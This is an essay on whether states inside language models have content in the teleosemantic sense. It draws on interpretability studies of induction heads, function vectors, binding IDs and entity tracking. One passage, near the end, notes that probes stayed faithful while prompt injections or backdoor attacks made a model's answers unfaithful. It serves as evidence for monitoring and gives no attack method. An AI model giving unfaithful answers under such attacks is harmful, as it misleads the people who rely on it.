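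Derived functions, rather than intentions, could explain how the new name refers. Lederman and Mahowald don't consider this option, and have some sympathy with denying that the name refers. Writers constantly introduce names and then use them for the same individual, so training could have favoured mechanisms that keep a name tied to whoever it was introduced for. "Marion Starlight" could then inherit the function of standing for Robespierre, though nobody intended it to. This would require the model to have linked the name to Robespierre in particular, and not just to have produced facts about some revolutionary after an invented name.

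### Accidental models and inserted activations

Three cases separate these accounts from historical ones. In the first, Swamp LLM, a fault fills a computer's disk with random bits that exactly match the weights of a trained model. For a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in 2 to the power of 128 billion. No test could distinguish the file from a downloaded copy, and probing or patching experiments would give the same results on both.

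In Lucky Pre-Training, developers start with random weights, as usual, but by chance these weights already predict text as well as any training could make them. The developers run the full training process anyway, and the weights end with the same values they started with.

In the third case, the dax is in box B according to the prompt, but an experimenter inserts the vector g(dax, F) as an activation in an ordinary trained model. The vector has a trained consumer, the lookup mechanism, but no Normal producer.

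| Account | Swamp LLM | Lucky Pre-Training | Inserted activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance from training | No content | Content only if keeping the weights in place counts as selection | No content |
| Deployment functions | Content once someone uses the model | Content once someone uses the model | Depends on the purpose of the run |
| Structural correspondence, with success set by training | No content | Content if training reinforced the model's dispositions | False content |
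| Interpretationism | The same beliefs as the trained model | The same beliefs as a normally trained model | A false belief, if the model's answers fit together |

Intention theorists disagree about Swamp LLM. Wheeler holds that an accidental duplicate would not state truths, because nobody designed it and it never learned from anything people meant. Deployment functions do not depend on how a model came about, so the duplicate would acquire them as soon as someone used it to answer questions.

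The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* gives a reason to accept that two identical files can differ in this way, though many people will feel that they can't. In a large enough universe, gas particles will somewhere form the pattern "1+1=2" by chance, and if present structure were enough for meaning, this pattern would mean something. James Diacoumis answers that the gas has no producer and consumer, whereas Swampman has both. Swamp LLM has both too. But Diacoumis concedes that without history it may be unclear which consumer fixes the content. Also, if Swamp LLM regularly confuses similar names, its present organisation doesn't determine whether this is an error or just one of the things it does.

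The historical verdict may not last long, either. Suppose a company finds the file and makes thousands of copies because it answers questions well. The copies then exist because the original answered well, so they meet Millikan's conditions for direct proper functions. Arguably, so do the parts of the copies that match the parts that helped the original to answer.

Lucky Pre-Training is harder to judge because the answer depends on how the developers measure the loss. Developers normally train on small batches of text, so even if the weights were ideal for the text as a whole, each batch would move them slightly and later batches would move them back. Training would then have kept the weights in place because they predicted well, which is close to what Garson requires for a persistence function, apart from the condition about competition. If the developers instead measured the loss over all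 the text, the gradient would be zero and no weight would ever move. Training would have corrected the weights if they had been worse, but it is doubtful that this explains why they are there.

For Williams, how the model uses the inserted activation and whether that use helps it succeed matter, not how the activation arose. On that account, the inserted vector seems to have the same content as a naturally formed one, and the content is false. An interpretationist would want to see more of the model's behaviour. If the model says that the dax is in box F and also denies that it is in box B, attributing a false belief explains both answers. If it still names the dax when someone asks what is in box B, the attribution predicts its behaviour badly. If functions come from deployment, the verdict depends on the task. The vector leads the model to answer the question wrongly, but if the experimenter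 is using the model to find out what the vector does, any answer serves that purpose.

On the inheritance view, a vector calculated from scratch has no more content than the random numbers that happened to match g(dax, F). The case of a vector copied from another run is less clear, since a linking mechanism made the original. Lederman and Mahowald hold that a photocopied page keeps the meaning of the original even if the machine copied it by accident. If the same is true of activations, a vector copied from a prompt in which the dax was in box F would still be a true representation of that dax, but the model would be using it to answer a question about a different story.

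Patching experiments can be informative whichever verdict is right. Suppose a biologist puts a mechanical bee in a hive and makes it dance at 60°, and the other bees fly off at 60° to the sun. The biologist has learned how bees respond to dances, even if the mechanical dance was not about nectar. Similarly, a researcher can learn from an inserted vector how the lookup mechanism responds to states the model forms itself.

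## Whether training gives the mechanisms a function to pass on

A state can inherit functions only from a mechanism that has some. The argument so far has assumed that training selects mechanisms for their effects. On teleosemantic theories, functions can come from biological evolution or from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "some other similar process". But gradient descent adjusts weights instead of copying genes, makes directed changes rather than random mutations, and usually works on a single model with no competitors. Any of these differences might make it too unlike evolution to give mechanisms functions.

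### How training builds a mechanism

A toy calculation shows what happens to the linking and lookup mechanisms during training. Let a be how strongly the linking mechanism writes a link, and b how strongly the lookup mechanism responds to it. The link affects the output only through the product ab. Suppose that the model predicts best when ab = 1:

L = (1 − ab)²

With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent adds 0.2 × b(1 − ab) to a, and 0.2 × a(1 − ab) to b. If the random initial weights give both mechanisms a strength of 0.1, ab starts at 0.01. It reaches 0.06 after five steps, 0.30 after ten, 0.78 after fifteen and 0.98 after twenty. Growth is slow at first because each mechanism gains only in proportion to the strength of the other. If both started at exactly zero, neither would change.

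Natural selection would get there differently. Imagine many copies of the model, each with a small random change to a, and let each copy leave c − L offspring, where c is a constant large enough to keep the number positive. If the changes have variance σ² and L′ is the slope of the loss, the average a in the next generation shifts by about

−σ²L′ / (c − L)

Gradient descent moves *a* in the same direction without making the copies. This similarity isn't enough for a historical theory, because two processes can lead to the same weights even if only one of them is selection.

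In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein say the crucial difference between training and natural selection is that training makes directed changes, but they don't think this matters to teleosemantics. They argue that in both cases a process of optimisation establishes a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. Their conclusion seems right, but this reason for it is too weak. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl also moves in whatever direction lowers its energy, and nobody thinks the ball has a function. A better reason is that Millikan's definition doesn't mention where new variants come from. If useful mutations were more common, the traits that spread would still have spread because of what they did. A mechanism in a network resembles those traits rather than the ball, because training strengthens it for its effect on predictions.

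Goldstein and Levinstein don't discuss copying or populations in this connection, and these are harder to dismiss.

### Whether weights reproduce

In *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (2023), Roloff explains that, for Millikan, B reproduces A if B resembles A in some respect because of how A is in that respect, so that if A had been different, B would have been correspondingly different. A photocopy reproduces the marks on the original page, but a child's left arm doesn't reproduce its parents' arms, because parents who had each lost an arm would still have a child with two.

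By this standard, each version of a model's weights reproduces the one before, with small changes. If the value of a had been a little higher at one step, it would have been a little higher at the next. But the standard is very easy to meet. In Millikan's own example, the Earth's position and velocity this year reproduce those of last year, though its orbit has no function.

She therefore also requires selection, which her full definition of a direct proper function expresses as a correlation. A character C must have correlated with an effect F, partly because C helped to cause F, across a set that included the thing's ancestors and also items without C. This correlation must also help to explain why the thing exists.

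The family could be the successive versions of the weights, where C is a strong connection between linking and lookup, and F is getting the right place looked up. Later versions had C and did F, while the earliest lacked C and mostly failed at F, so C and F are correlated. It is doubtful that this correlation explains the present weights in the way that selection would. The early versions turned into the later ones rather than losing out to them. Each step changed the weights according to the slope of the loss, which measures how the loss would respond to small changes that nobody had actually made.

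One could reply that the slope measures how C and F go together, since it is calculated from the model's actual performance on actual text. This reply captures much of the point of the definition but fits its wording only loosely, because the definition mentions a set of items. The reply fits even less well with Millikan's later requirement that a trait must have beaten actual competitors.

Literal copying begins once training ends, when companies copy the file of weights to thousands of machines. They also train several candidates and release the best, so there is real competition, but they choose between whole models. Suppose a company trains ten models that all track locations equally well, and releases the politest. Every copy then contains a linking mechanism, but the company didn't choose the model for it. Roloff draws the same distinction between selection of a thing and selection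 for one of its characters. Choosing among candidates gives the linking mechanism a function only if some of them lacked it or had a worse one, and did worse as a result.

Treating the computations in separate runs of the model as a family doesn't avoid the problem either. Hearts form a family only because selection gave genes the function of making them. If we compare the weights to genes and the computation in each run to a heart, those computations form a family only if training favoured the weights for producing them, which is the point in dispute.

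### What survives training

Persistence functions fit training better, since they don't require copying. Developers commonly apply weight decay, which shrinks weights by a small fraction at every step. If decay removes 1% of a and b at each step in the toy calculation, ab settles at 0.95, where the growth from improving prediction exactly offsets the decay. If the training text stopped containing anything to look up, a and b would each halve about every 70 steps. So a mechanism that is still strong late in training is there partly because it has remained useful.

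*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) treats training in general this way, examining which learned patterns persist when repeated exposure reinforces them and processes such as weight decay erode them. The study found that survival depended on conditions and on the history of training even among patterns that had occurred equally often, so a pattern's frequency in the text doesn't by itself determine whether the model retains it.

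Roloff argues that defenders of persistence functions have not yet given a workable account of what a population is. Roloff also argues that these functions explain less than ordinary ones, which makes them at best a marginal case. This second objection has limited force against the inheritance view, because that view needs to explain only why a mechanism is present in a particular trained model and its copies.

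The first is more serious. A single model can't be a population of models, but its mechanisms might count as a population if they affect one another's chances of persisting, as Garson requires. The mechanisms use the same attention heads and vectors, and when one has removed most of the error, little gradient is left to strengthen another. Experiments on in-context learning provide some evidence about whether mechanisms compete in this way.

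### Whether teleosemantics presupposes a user

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) raises a more general difficulty for teleosemantic theories, on which a state has content only if something downstream already uses it to guide behaviour. Wu accepts that natural selection can operate where nothing represents anything. But if the theory has to start from states that already have an organised use, it can't explain how a system without representations first came to have any. Wu distinguishes this from ordinary incompleteness because the theory assumes part of what it would have to explain.

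The toy calculation suggests an answer for networks. Before training, the lookup mechanism responds to the link with a strength of 0.1, only because of the random initial weights. This causal connection is accidental and no more representational than a leaf's movement in the wind. Training then strengthens both the production of the link and the response to it, and each step needs only the connection left by the previous one. The organised use results from this process. There may be no exact step at which it begins, as with most things that develop gradually.

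Wu could reply that this explains only a useful statistical encoding, a state that captures regularities in data. For Wu, a representation must also be used in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and its errors must count as failures within the system's own organisation, not just for an outside observer. Millikan's theory bases its standard of failure on history, so it doesn't require the system to detect its own mistakes. A frog's signal can be false even if nothing in the frog registers the error. This disagreement about how much representation involves would remain even if everyone agreed on how the lookup mechanism arose.

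Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the Hard Problem of Content*, discuss a related objection based on Hutto and Myin's view that basic minds "target, but do not contentfully represent" particular things. Applied here, this view would allow the dax–B state to target a pairing without having content. The state could still inherit a function and fail to perform it, so the objection challenges the step from function to content more than the claim that training confers functions.

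### The induction head

Whether training kept a particular mechanism for its effects is a question about that mechanism's history. Researchers know most about the history of the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Take the sequence "dax key fep bead dax", and treat each word as one token. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer adds to each position some information about the token before it:

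| Position | Token | Information added | Match when the model reads the second "dax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dax | None | Weak |
| 2 | key | "dax" came before | Strong |
| 3 | fep | "key" came before | Weak |
| 4 | bead | "fep" came before | Weak |
| 5 | dax | "bead" came before | Weak |

At position 5, the induction head in the later layer attends to position 2 because that position comes right after "dax". The head copies the information that the token there is "key" and raises the probability that "key" comes next. This copying strategy fails when a prompt mentions the box before the dax. If a state that serves this strategy is about anything, it is about the order of words.

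Olsson and colleagues connected these heads with in-context learning in 2022. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, after a few billion tokens, this measure improved abruptly, and induction heads formed at the same time. One-layer models, which can't form these heads, did not show the abrupt improvement. When they altered the architecture so that the heads could form more easily, the improvement shifted to match.

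In small models, ablating the induction heads (removing their contribution and measuring the effect) eliminated much of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together.

In biology, what an organ does now is weak evidence of why it evolved. Ablating a network's attention head gives better evidence of why the head persists if researchers do it while the model is still training. If the head lowers the loss on the training text, the gradient normally opposes changes that would weaken it, including those from weight decay, so its usefulness helps explain why it is still there at the next step. Ablating a finished model on some other task doesn't support the same inference.

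### In-context learning that comes and goes

In-context learning can also fade if training continues. To find out why, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labeled characters, then another example of one of them for the model to label. Since a character kept the same label throughout training, the model could either copy the label from the sequence or store it in its weights. To see which it had done, the researchers swapped the two labels in the sequence. A model that relied on the sequence would then give the swapped label, and one that relied on its weights would give the usual label.

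At first, the models relied on the sequence. With more training, they moved to a hybrid strategy in which they output whichever label in the sequence their weights associated with the character. The two strategies coexisted from roughly 3 million to 20 million training sequences, after which the hybrid dominated.

Both strategies used the same heads in the second layer, which find a label and copy it to the output. The change was in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to their own position. The researchers checked this by giving earlier versions of the model the second-layer weights from the end of training. Versions from after the first stretch of training behaved much as they had with their own weights.

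The strategies competed, but they also helped each other. When the task could be solved only by using the sequence, models trained from scratch learned very slowly. They learned quickly if the researchers gave them a second layer from a model that had ended up with the hybrid. But once a model had fully developed the hybrid, further training on the original data never produced in-context learning.

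This is evidence that mechanisms in one network affect one another's chances of persisting, as Garson's definition of a population requires. Roloff's demand for a better account is also reasonable, because synapses are separate things but these strategies share half of their parts, so it is unclear what the individuals in the population are.

The most direct evidence about retention comes from a change to the data. Normally, the sequence contained a different drawing of the character that the model had to label. When Singh and colleagues used the identical drawing, copying from the sequence became easier and in-context learning persisted, including in models with twelve layers. This tested whether training kept a strategy when it became more useful, which ablation alone can't show.

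Singh and colleagues conclude that in-context learning appeared partly because it reduced the loss, but also because it lay close to the path toward the hybrid and formed faster. It can still have a selected function, because its usefulness in reducing the loss need only be part of the explanation. Garson notes that even when selection favoured a trait for some effect, that is only part of the causal explanation of why the population still contains the trait.

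Garson also ties a trait's function to what selection has recently favoured it for. By this standard, the second-layer heads in these models no longer have the function of supporting in-context learning by the end of training. They do copy whichever label the first layer picks out throughout training, and Millikan's descriptive generality requirement favours this more general description. The abrupt improvement seen in 2022 therefore isn't enough to determine an induction head's function in a finished language model. One would also need to know what kept the head in place late in training. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt found that some heads that begin as induction heads later take on a different role, helping to produce function vectors.

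### Tasks that training has seen and tasks that it hasn't

A function vector is an activation that carries a task the model has inferred from examples, and that researchers can insert into a run without examples. To obtain one, they find the few attention heads that most affect in-context performance and add up those heads' outputs at the last token of the prompt.

Some of these vectors may not need to inherit a function. Suppose a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small". Ordinary text often contrasts opposites, so the model will have formed states for this task many times during training. If those states helped prediction, and this is why the weights still produce them, the vector formed for this prompt belongs to the same family and has the direct function of getting the model to give opposites.

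Suppose the task is to give the last letter of a word's opposite, so the prompt pairs "hot" with "d" and "big" with "l". If nothing in the training text resembled this task, the vector belongs to no such family. It can have a function only by deriving one from heads whose function is to form a state for whatever task the examples illustrate. Parts of the vector might still belong to existing families, one for opposites and one for last letters.

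Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, show that familiar tasks are harder to delimit than this suggests. They studied seven relations, including opposites, translation and cause and effect, in four models, and presented each relation in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Function vectors for the same relation in different formats were nearly orthogonal. So a vector for opposites in multiple-choice questions may not belong to the same family as one for opposites in a plain list. A model that handles a relation well in familiar formats could still need a new type of state for it in a sufficiently unfamiliar one.

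The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads were largely different from the ones with the largest causal effect. In Llama-3.1-70B, the top twenty heads in each group had none in common.

The two kinds of vector also had different effects. The researchers gave this model a prompt that mixed opposites with translation into French and ended with "salty". A function vector taken from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but one taken from multiple-choice questions mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when taken from the open-ended questions and by 35 when taken from the multiple-choice ones. But they could only amplify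 a task that was already present, and did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

A probe would favour the concept vector as the representation of "opposite" because it stays much the same across formats. But on a consumer-based theory, if nothing downstream had ever used the concept vector, prediction error would never have shaped it, and it would have no function to represent anything. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that it might detect the task while function vectors carry it out, or that it might belong to a backup circuit. Either role could give it a function, but a backup circuit would need to have made some difference during training, perhaps on prompts where the main circuit did badly. There is a stronger case that the function vector has a function, though its content may be as specific as "give the opposite, in the format of a multiple-choice answer".

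How the heads build these vectors matters for the derived route. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, obtained a separate vector vᵢ for each example by blocking the final token's attention to all the others. They found that the vector for the whole prompt is approximately a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The fit was close, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means identical directions. Inserting the reconstructed vector into prompts without examples reproduced most of the original vector's effect on answers.

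The researchers fitted one set of weights across many prompts, so the weights reflect an example's position and not its particular words. This is some evidence of a general rule for combining examples, which is the kind of rule that distinguishes Millikan's calculating machine from the one that looks up every sum in a chart. But the rule doesn't explain where each example's vector comes from, and the vectors might still come from something like a chart of familiar tasks.

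The heads also respond to how informative an example is. If the task is to capitalise words, "Paris" paired with "Paris" is ambiguous because it fits both capitalising and plain copying, while "rome" paired with "Rome" fits only capitalising. When a prompt mixed ambiguous and clear examples, the heads gave more attention to the clear ones, and even more when information could pass between examples. Wang and colleagues traced this difference to the vectors that attention uses for matching. The difference disappeared when they replaced the ambiguous examples' vectors with vectors from clear examples.

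This helps identify the adaptor, which was hard in the case of the child who first hears of democracy in a lesson about Athens. If a prompt contains one clear example, only one of the candidate tasks fits the whole prompt, and the heads tend to give that example extra weight. If every example is ambiguous, the prompt doesn't determine a single task, and it may be indeterminate which task the vector is supposed to carry.

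The last-letter task would be a good test of the derived route. Researchers could obtain a vector from each example, combine the vectors with weights fitted on other tasks, and insert the result into a prompt containing only a new word. If the model then gave the last letter of the word's opposite, this would suggest that the heads follow a general rule extending to tasks that training never favoured individually. If the method worked only for familiar tasks, that would not affect the case for direct functions, but it would weaken the case that these heads have a general function for a new vector to inherit.

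## Variable bindings: states with an identifiable producer and consumer

The schematic dax circuit had one mechanism that linked names to places and another that looked up the links. Experiments since 2023 have shown roughly how real models do this. For a link to have a derived function, its producer must work for arbitrary pairs, and the states it forms must correspond systematically to those pairs. A later mechanism must also read the states, and through that reading the producer must bring about a further result, such as a correct answer.

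### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the model LLaMA-30b prompts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model keeps the pairs apart with binding IDs, which are abstract tags. Alice and France get one tag, and Bob and Thailand get another. When the question is about Bob, the model looks for the country that has Bob's tag. If e is the k-th name and a is the k-th country, their activations are

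Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms carry the identity of the name or country, and the b terms carry the tag.

They first replaced the activation at one country with one from a country in another prompt. When Italy replaced France, the model answered as if Alice lived in Rome, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. They also altered the activations' position information so that the two countries or the two names traded places. This made little difference, so the tag isn't just a word's location in the text.

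To test the tags themselves, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between second-place and first-place activations over 500 samples. The names and countries cancelled out, leaving the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to one activation and subtracting it from the other let them swap the tags without changing the words. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original prompt.

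| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model give the other person's city almost every time, and swapping both sets restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The answers changed as expected from the swaps, which supports both a systematic mapping and a consumer. Because the other activations from the context were held fixed, the effect came from whatever reads the tags once the question arrives.

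A single tag is not enough when a text relates each person to several things. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts in which, for instance, each person comes from one city and lives in another. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the activations at the city names formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. Shifting an activation by one step along the grid lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the answer in the next cell. The mapping is systematic, as Mallory argued it is for word embeddings.

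### Whether the producer handles arbitrary pairs

A mechanism specific to people and countries would be of little use for the dax. Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the mechanism is more general by removing the tags from prompts with three people and three countries, then adding tags taken from other tasks. The task's own tags gave an accuracy of 0.88, and chance was 0.33. Tags from prompts about fruit gave 0.80, those from prompts about coloured shapes gave 0.71, and those from short biographies gave only 0.47. They also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism, so binding IDs are widespread but not universal.

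Training data seems to determine whether a general mechanism develops. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of arbitrary tokens. Each prompt contained three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens for the model to complete in the same pattern. They then replaced the model's average state for one pattern with its average state for the other, and counted how often the answer switched.

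With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the answer switched in only 5% of cases, but with 500 or more it switched in nearly all of them. The models with 100 tokens still solved new prompts, so they must have used another method. As with Millikan's two adding machines, you can't tell from correct outputs which method a model uses. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the figure for 100 tokens to 95%. Training for much longer also eventually produced the abstract state, even with few tokens.

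On a second task, which required linking entities to attributes, variety in the data again determined whether binding IDs emerged. The architecture made no difference, and even networks without attention showed a signature of the mechanism. These networks are small and were trained on a single task, but they provide evidence about how the mechanism develops during training, which experiments on finished language models can't provide. The general mechanism appeared most readily when the data made shortcuts useless, as one would expect if training favoured it because it works across arbitrary pairs.

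### How the model looks up a pair

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes the consumer in more detail. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. According to the paper, Llama-3-70B-Instruct marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the activation at "coffee", where they serve as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model also copies their marks to the end of the question, where they serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves what is stored there. The paper calls the retrieved content the payload and the whole process a lookback.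 A lookback differs from an induction head, which passes information only to the next token.

The model needs two lookbacks to answer. The first retrieves only the mark "second drink", and the second uses that mark as a pointer to retrieve "coffee". To distinguish the pointer from the drink it retrieves, the researchers wrote a second story in which Carla's cup came first and held tea. They then patched the final token's activation from this story into the original. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At those layers, the activation must have carried something like "first drink", which refers to beer in the original story.

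This is good evidence that the model achieves one effect through another. The first lookback depends on marks the model placed earlier at the drinks, and the second depends on the result of the first. Roloff's definition requires this kind of series.

With more pairs, the order of mention becomes a poor guide. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to twenty groups in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They distinguish three ways of retrieving an answer. Suppose Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Ann comes second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers patched the final token from the second prompt into the first:

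| Mechanism | What the patched state specifies | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | The group containing Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |

The reflexive mechanism matters for questions like "Who loves tea?" Attention only reaches earlier tokens, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about the tea that comes after it, and the model needs another way to point to Tim. To check that the patched state was a pointer and not already the answer, the researchers changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which the first prompt didn't mention. Patching at the same layer no longer made the model answer "cod", because the state there was a pointer and the first prompt contained nothing for it to point to. Patching one layer later did produce "cod".

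In a list of twenty groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the probabilities Gemma-2-2b-it gave to the possible answers with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than assuming all the answers were equally likely.

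So the schematic circuit was too simple in having only one lookup mechanism. The derived function still holds, because all three mechanisms lead to the same pair on an ordinary prompt. Each could have contributed to good predictions in training only when the text had paired those two things.

### Links that survive a change, and links that nothing reads

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) describes an experiment in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the prompt then has the two boxes swap contents. The four Gemma and Llama models seem to keep the original links between boxes and contents, rather than replacing them, and to redirect the pointer when the question arrives, so that when asked about Box R, they look up what was first in Box S. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for an accuracy of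 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads.

After the swap, the model still has a state linking Box R to the rabbit, though the rabbit is now in Box S. By Millikan's rule, the state is a true representation of the original arrangement, because the consumer combines it with information about the swap, and this succeeds only if the rabbit was in Box R at the start. If the state meant that the rabbit is in Box R now, the model would be using a false representation to get the right answer.

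Other information goes unread, at least for some purposes. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." A probe could recover Alice's trait from the activations for either sentence. But when the researchers changed the information about Alice in the activations for Bob's sentence, the model's answers about who was tall stayed the same. Changing the activations for Alice's own sentence did affect the answers.

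The copy at Bob's sentence still helped the model work out who came after Alice and whether two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. It may therefore have derived functions related to comparing neighbours, but this experiment gives no reason to think it has the function of answering questions about Alice alone.

### Three ways to get a binding wrong

Models make more mistakes as the number of pairs grows. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, listed entities with a task assigned to each, then asked for one of the tasks. In eleven models with up to 3 billion parameters, the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway to chance grew roughly as the 0.82 power of model size. But on a coarser measure that covered larger models, Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters managed between three and six pairs, while the 3-billion-parameter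 Qwen2.5 reached the test's maximum of 24.

Suppose a model reads a long list, and then says that the dax is in box F when the text put it in box B. Besides a false link or a faulty lookup, there is a third possibility, which is that the model formed no usable link and guessed. Ravulapalli and Chadha show why counting errors can't settle this. Let s be the probability that the model retains the link, a the probability that it finds a retained link, and b the probability of guessing correctly. Then recall is

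p = b + (1 − b)sa

If b is 0.04 and recall is 0.52, then sa is 0.5. The model might retain every link and retrieve half of them, or retain half of the links and retrieve all of those.

Interventions can do better. Oh and Demberg altered the pointer at the end of the question in some runs, and the tags on the boxes and objects in others. A researcher could use the same technique to repair one side at a time, with replacements taken from runs in which the model answers correctly:

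| Fault | Result of repairing the pointer | Result of repairing the stored link |
|---|---|---|
| False link | Still "F", however the question is worded | "B" |
| Correct link, misread | "B" | Still wrong |
| No usable link | No consistent answer | "B" |

The method depends on how the model's computation is split between the two sides. In Gemma-2-9B, changing either side alone redirected attention, and changing both together largely cancelled that effect. In the two Llama models, changing the pointer did little, so a failed repair there would not be informative.

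Confusion between neighbouring groups doesn't fit neatly into any one row. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in a state that specified a group in the middle of the list, the model often chose a nearby group instead. The lexical and reflexive signals still picked out single groups sharply, which suggests that the links were intact and the positional lookup misread them. But the fault could also lie in the tags. Feng and Steinhardt found that when they moved two binding IDs close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs. If the dax's tag is equally close to those of boxes B and F, the lookup has no definite response to it, and the mapping rule assigns the state no definite box. In that case, the model would have failed to form a usable link rather than formed a false one.

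In Ravulapalli and Chadha's trials, which put 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question, wrong answers came from neighbouring pairs no more often than expected by chance. A pair's place in the list helped predict whether the model would get it wrong, but how much the entities' activations overlapped added almost nothing to that prediction.

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that a model can form correct links and still give wrong answers. Its probes decode whole propositions from activations, such as that Greg works as a nurse. The decoded propositions stayed faithful to the prompt even when prompt injections, backdoor attacks or gender bias made the model's answers unfaithful. Given Bogdan and Lindsey's result, we would also want to know whether the model normally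 uses the decoded information to answer. Repairing the pointer, or whatever follows it, would test this.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a missing link. Its prompts describe seven boxes, then objects being put in, taken out and moved around. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token detected whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 0.9 accuracy. Probes for the location of every object, regardless of the question, stayed below 0.3. The model apparently never builds a complete record of the boxes, and instead collects the relevant information when it reaches the question.

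The model also handles removal crudely. When the prompt takes a jar out of Box 2, the model attaches a tag that suppresses "jar" as an answer in general, not just for Box 2. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new failures, which they then observed and partly corrected by cancelling the tag. Suppose another jar is still in Box 5 and the model leaves it out. This error involves a missing representation, because the model has formed no state for the removal from Box 2 in particular. It may also involve a false one. If such tags helped in training because a removed object was usually gone from the whole scene, then the tag's content is that there is no jar, which is false.

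Grammar alone can cause a failure too. Bogdan and Lindsey used sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", in which two links have to share the word "food". Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on questions about these sentences, and several much larger models often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models did almost perfectly when each link had its own sentence. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that a model could score 75% by storing one link for each object and guessing the other, so even a fairly good score doesn't show that a model stored every link.

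### Whether a tag is only a pointer

Someone could accept these findings and still deny that a binding tag is about anything. A tag that joins Alice to France in one prompt can join a square to the colour red in another, just as a cloakroom ticket keeps the same number whoever's coat is on the hook. Ravulapalli and Chadha give another reason for doubt. When the model processes "Alice", it hasn't yet reached "France", so the activation at "Alice" can't encode where Alice lives and can at most hold an address that a later activation will share.

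This is right about the tag alone. But when Feng and Steinhardt swapped both sets of tags, the answers hardly changed, so it doesn't matter which tag a pair has. It matters that the name and the country have the same one. The best candidate for something with content is therefore the tagged pair as a whole:

Γ_E(n, k) together with Γ_A(x, k) is true if and only if n belongs with x

The tag k appears on the left but not on the right. Similarly, neither ticket in the cloakroom refers to a coat's owner, but the match between the ticket on the coat and the one in your hand indicates that the coat is yours. An attendant who mixes up the tickets makes a mistake, even though no number is false. Millikan takes a similar view of the relation between a chameleon's skin and its background.

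Dai and colleagues give some reason to think the tags aren't purely arbitrary either. They compared texts in which a person works as one thing, serves as another, and hates or dislikes being something else. Relations with similar meanings produced similar values in the part of the activation that carries the grid. Purely arbitrary tags, like cloakroom tickets, wouldn't vary with what they label. But this shows only that the tags carry some information about the relation. The whole pair is still needed to determine who has which job.

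A pointer can also have a modest content of its own. In the story about drinks, the state that carries "first drink" leads attention to whichever drink came first. In training, this would have helped only when that drink was the answer, so on Millikan's rule the state is true if the first drink answers the question, and it isn't about beer. It would be false if the model formed it in response to a question about the second drink.

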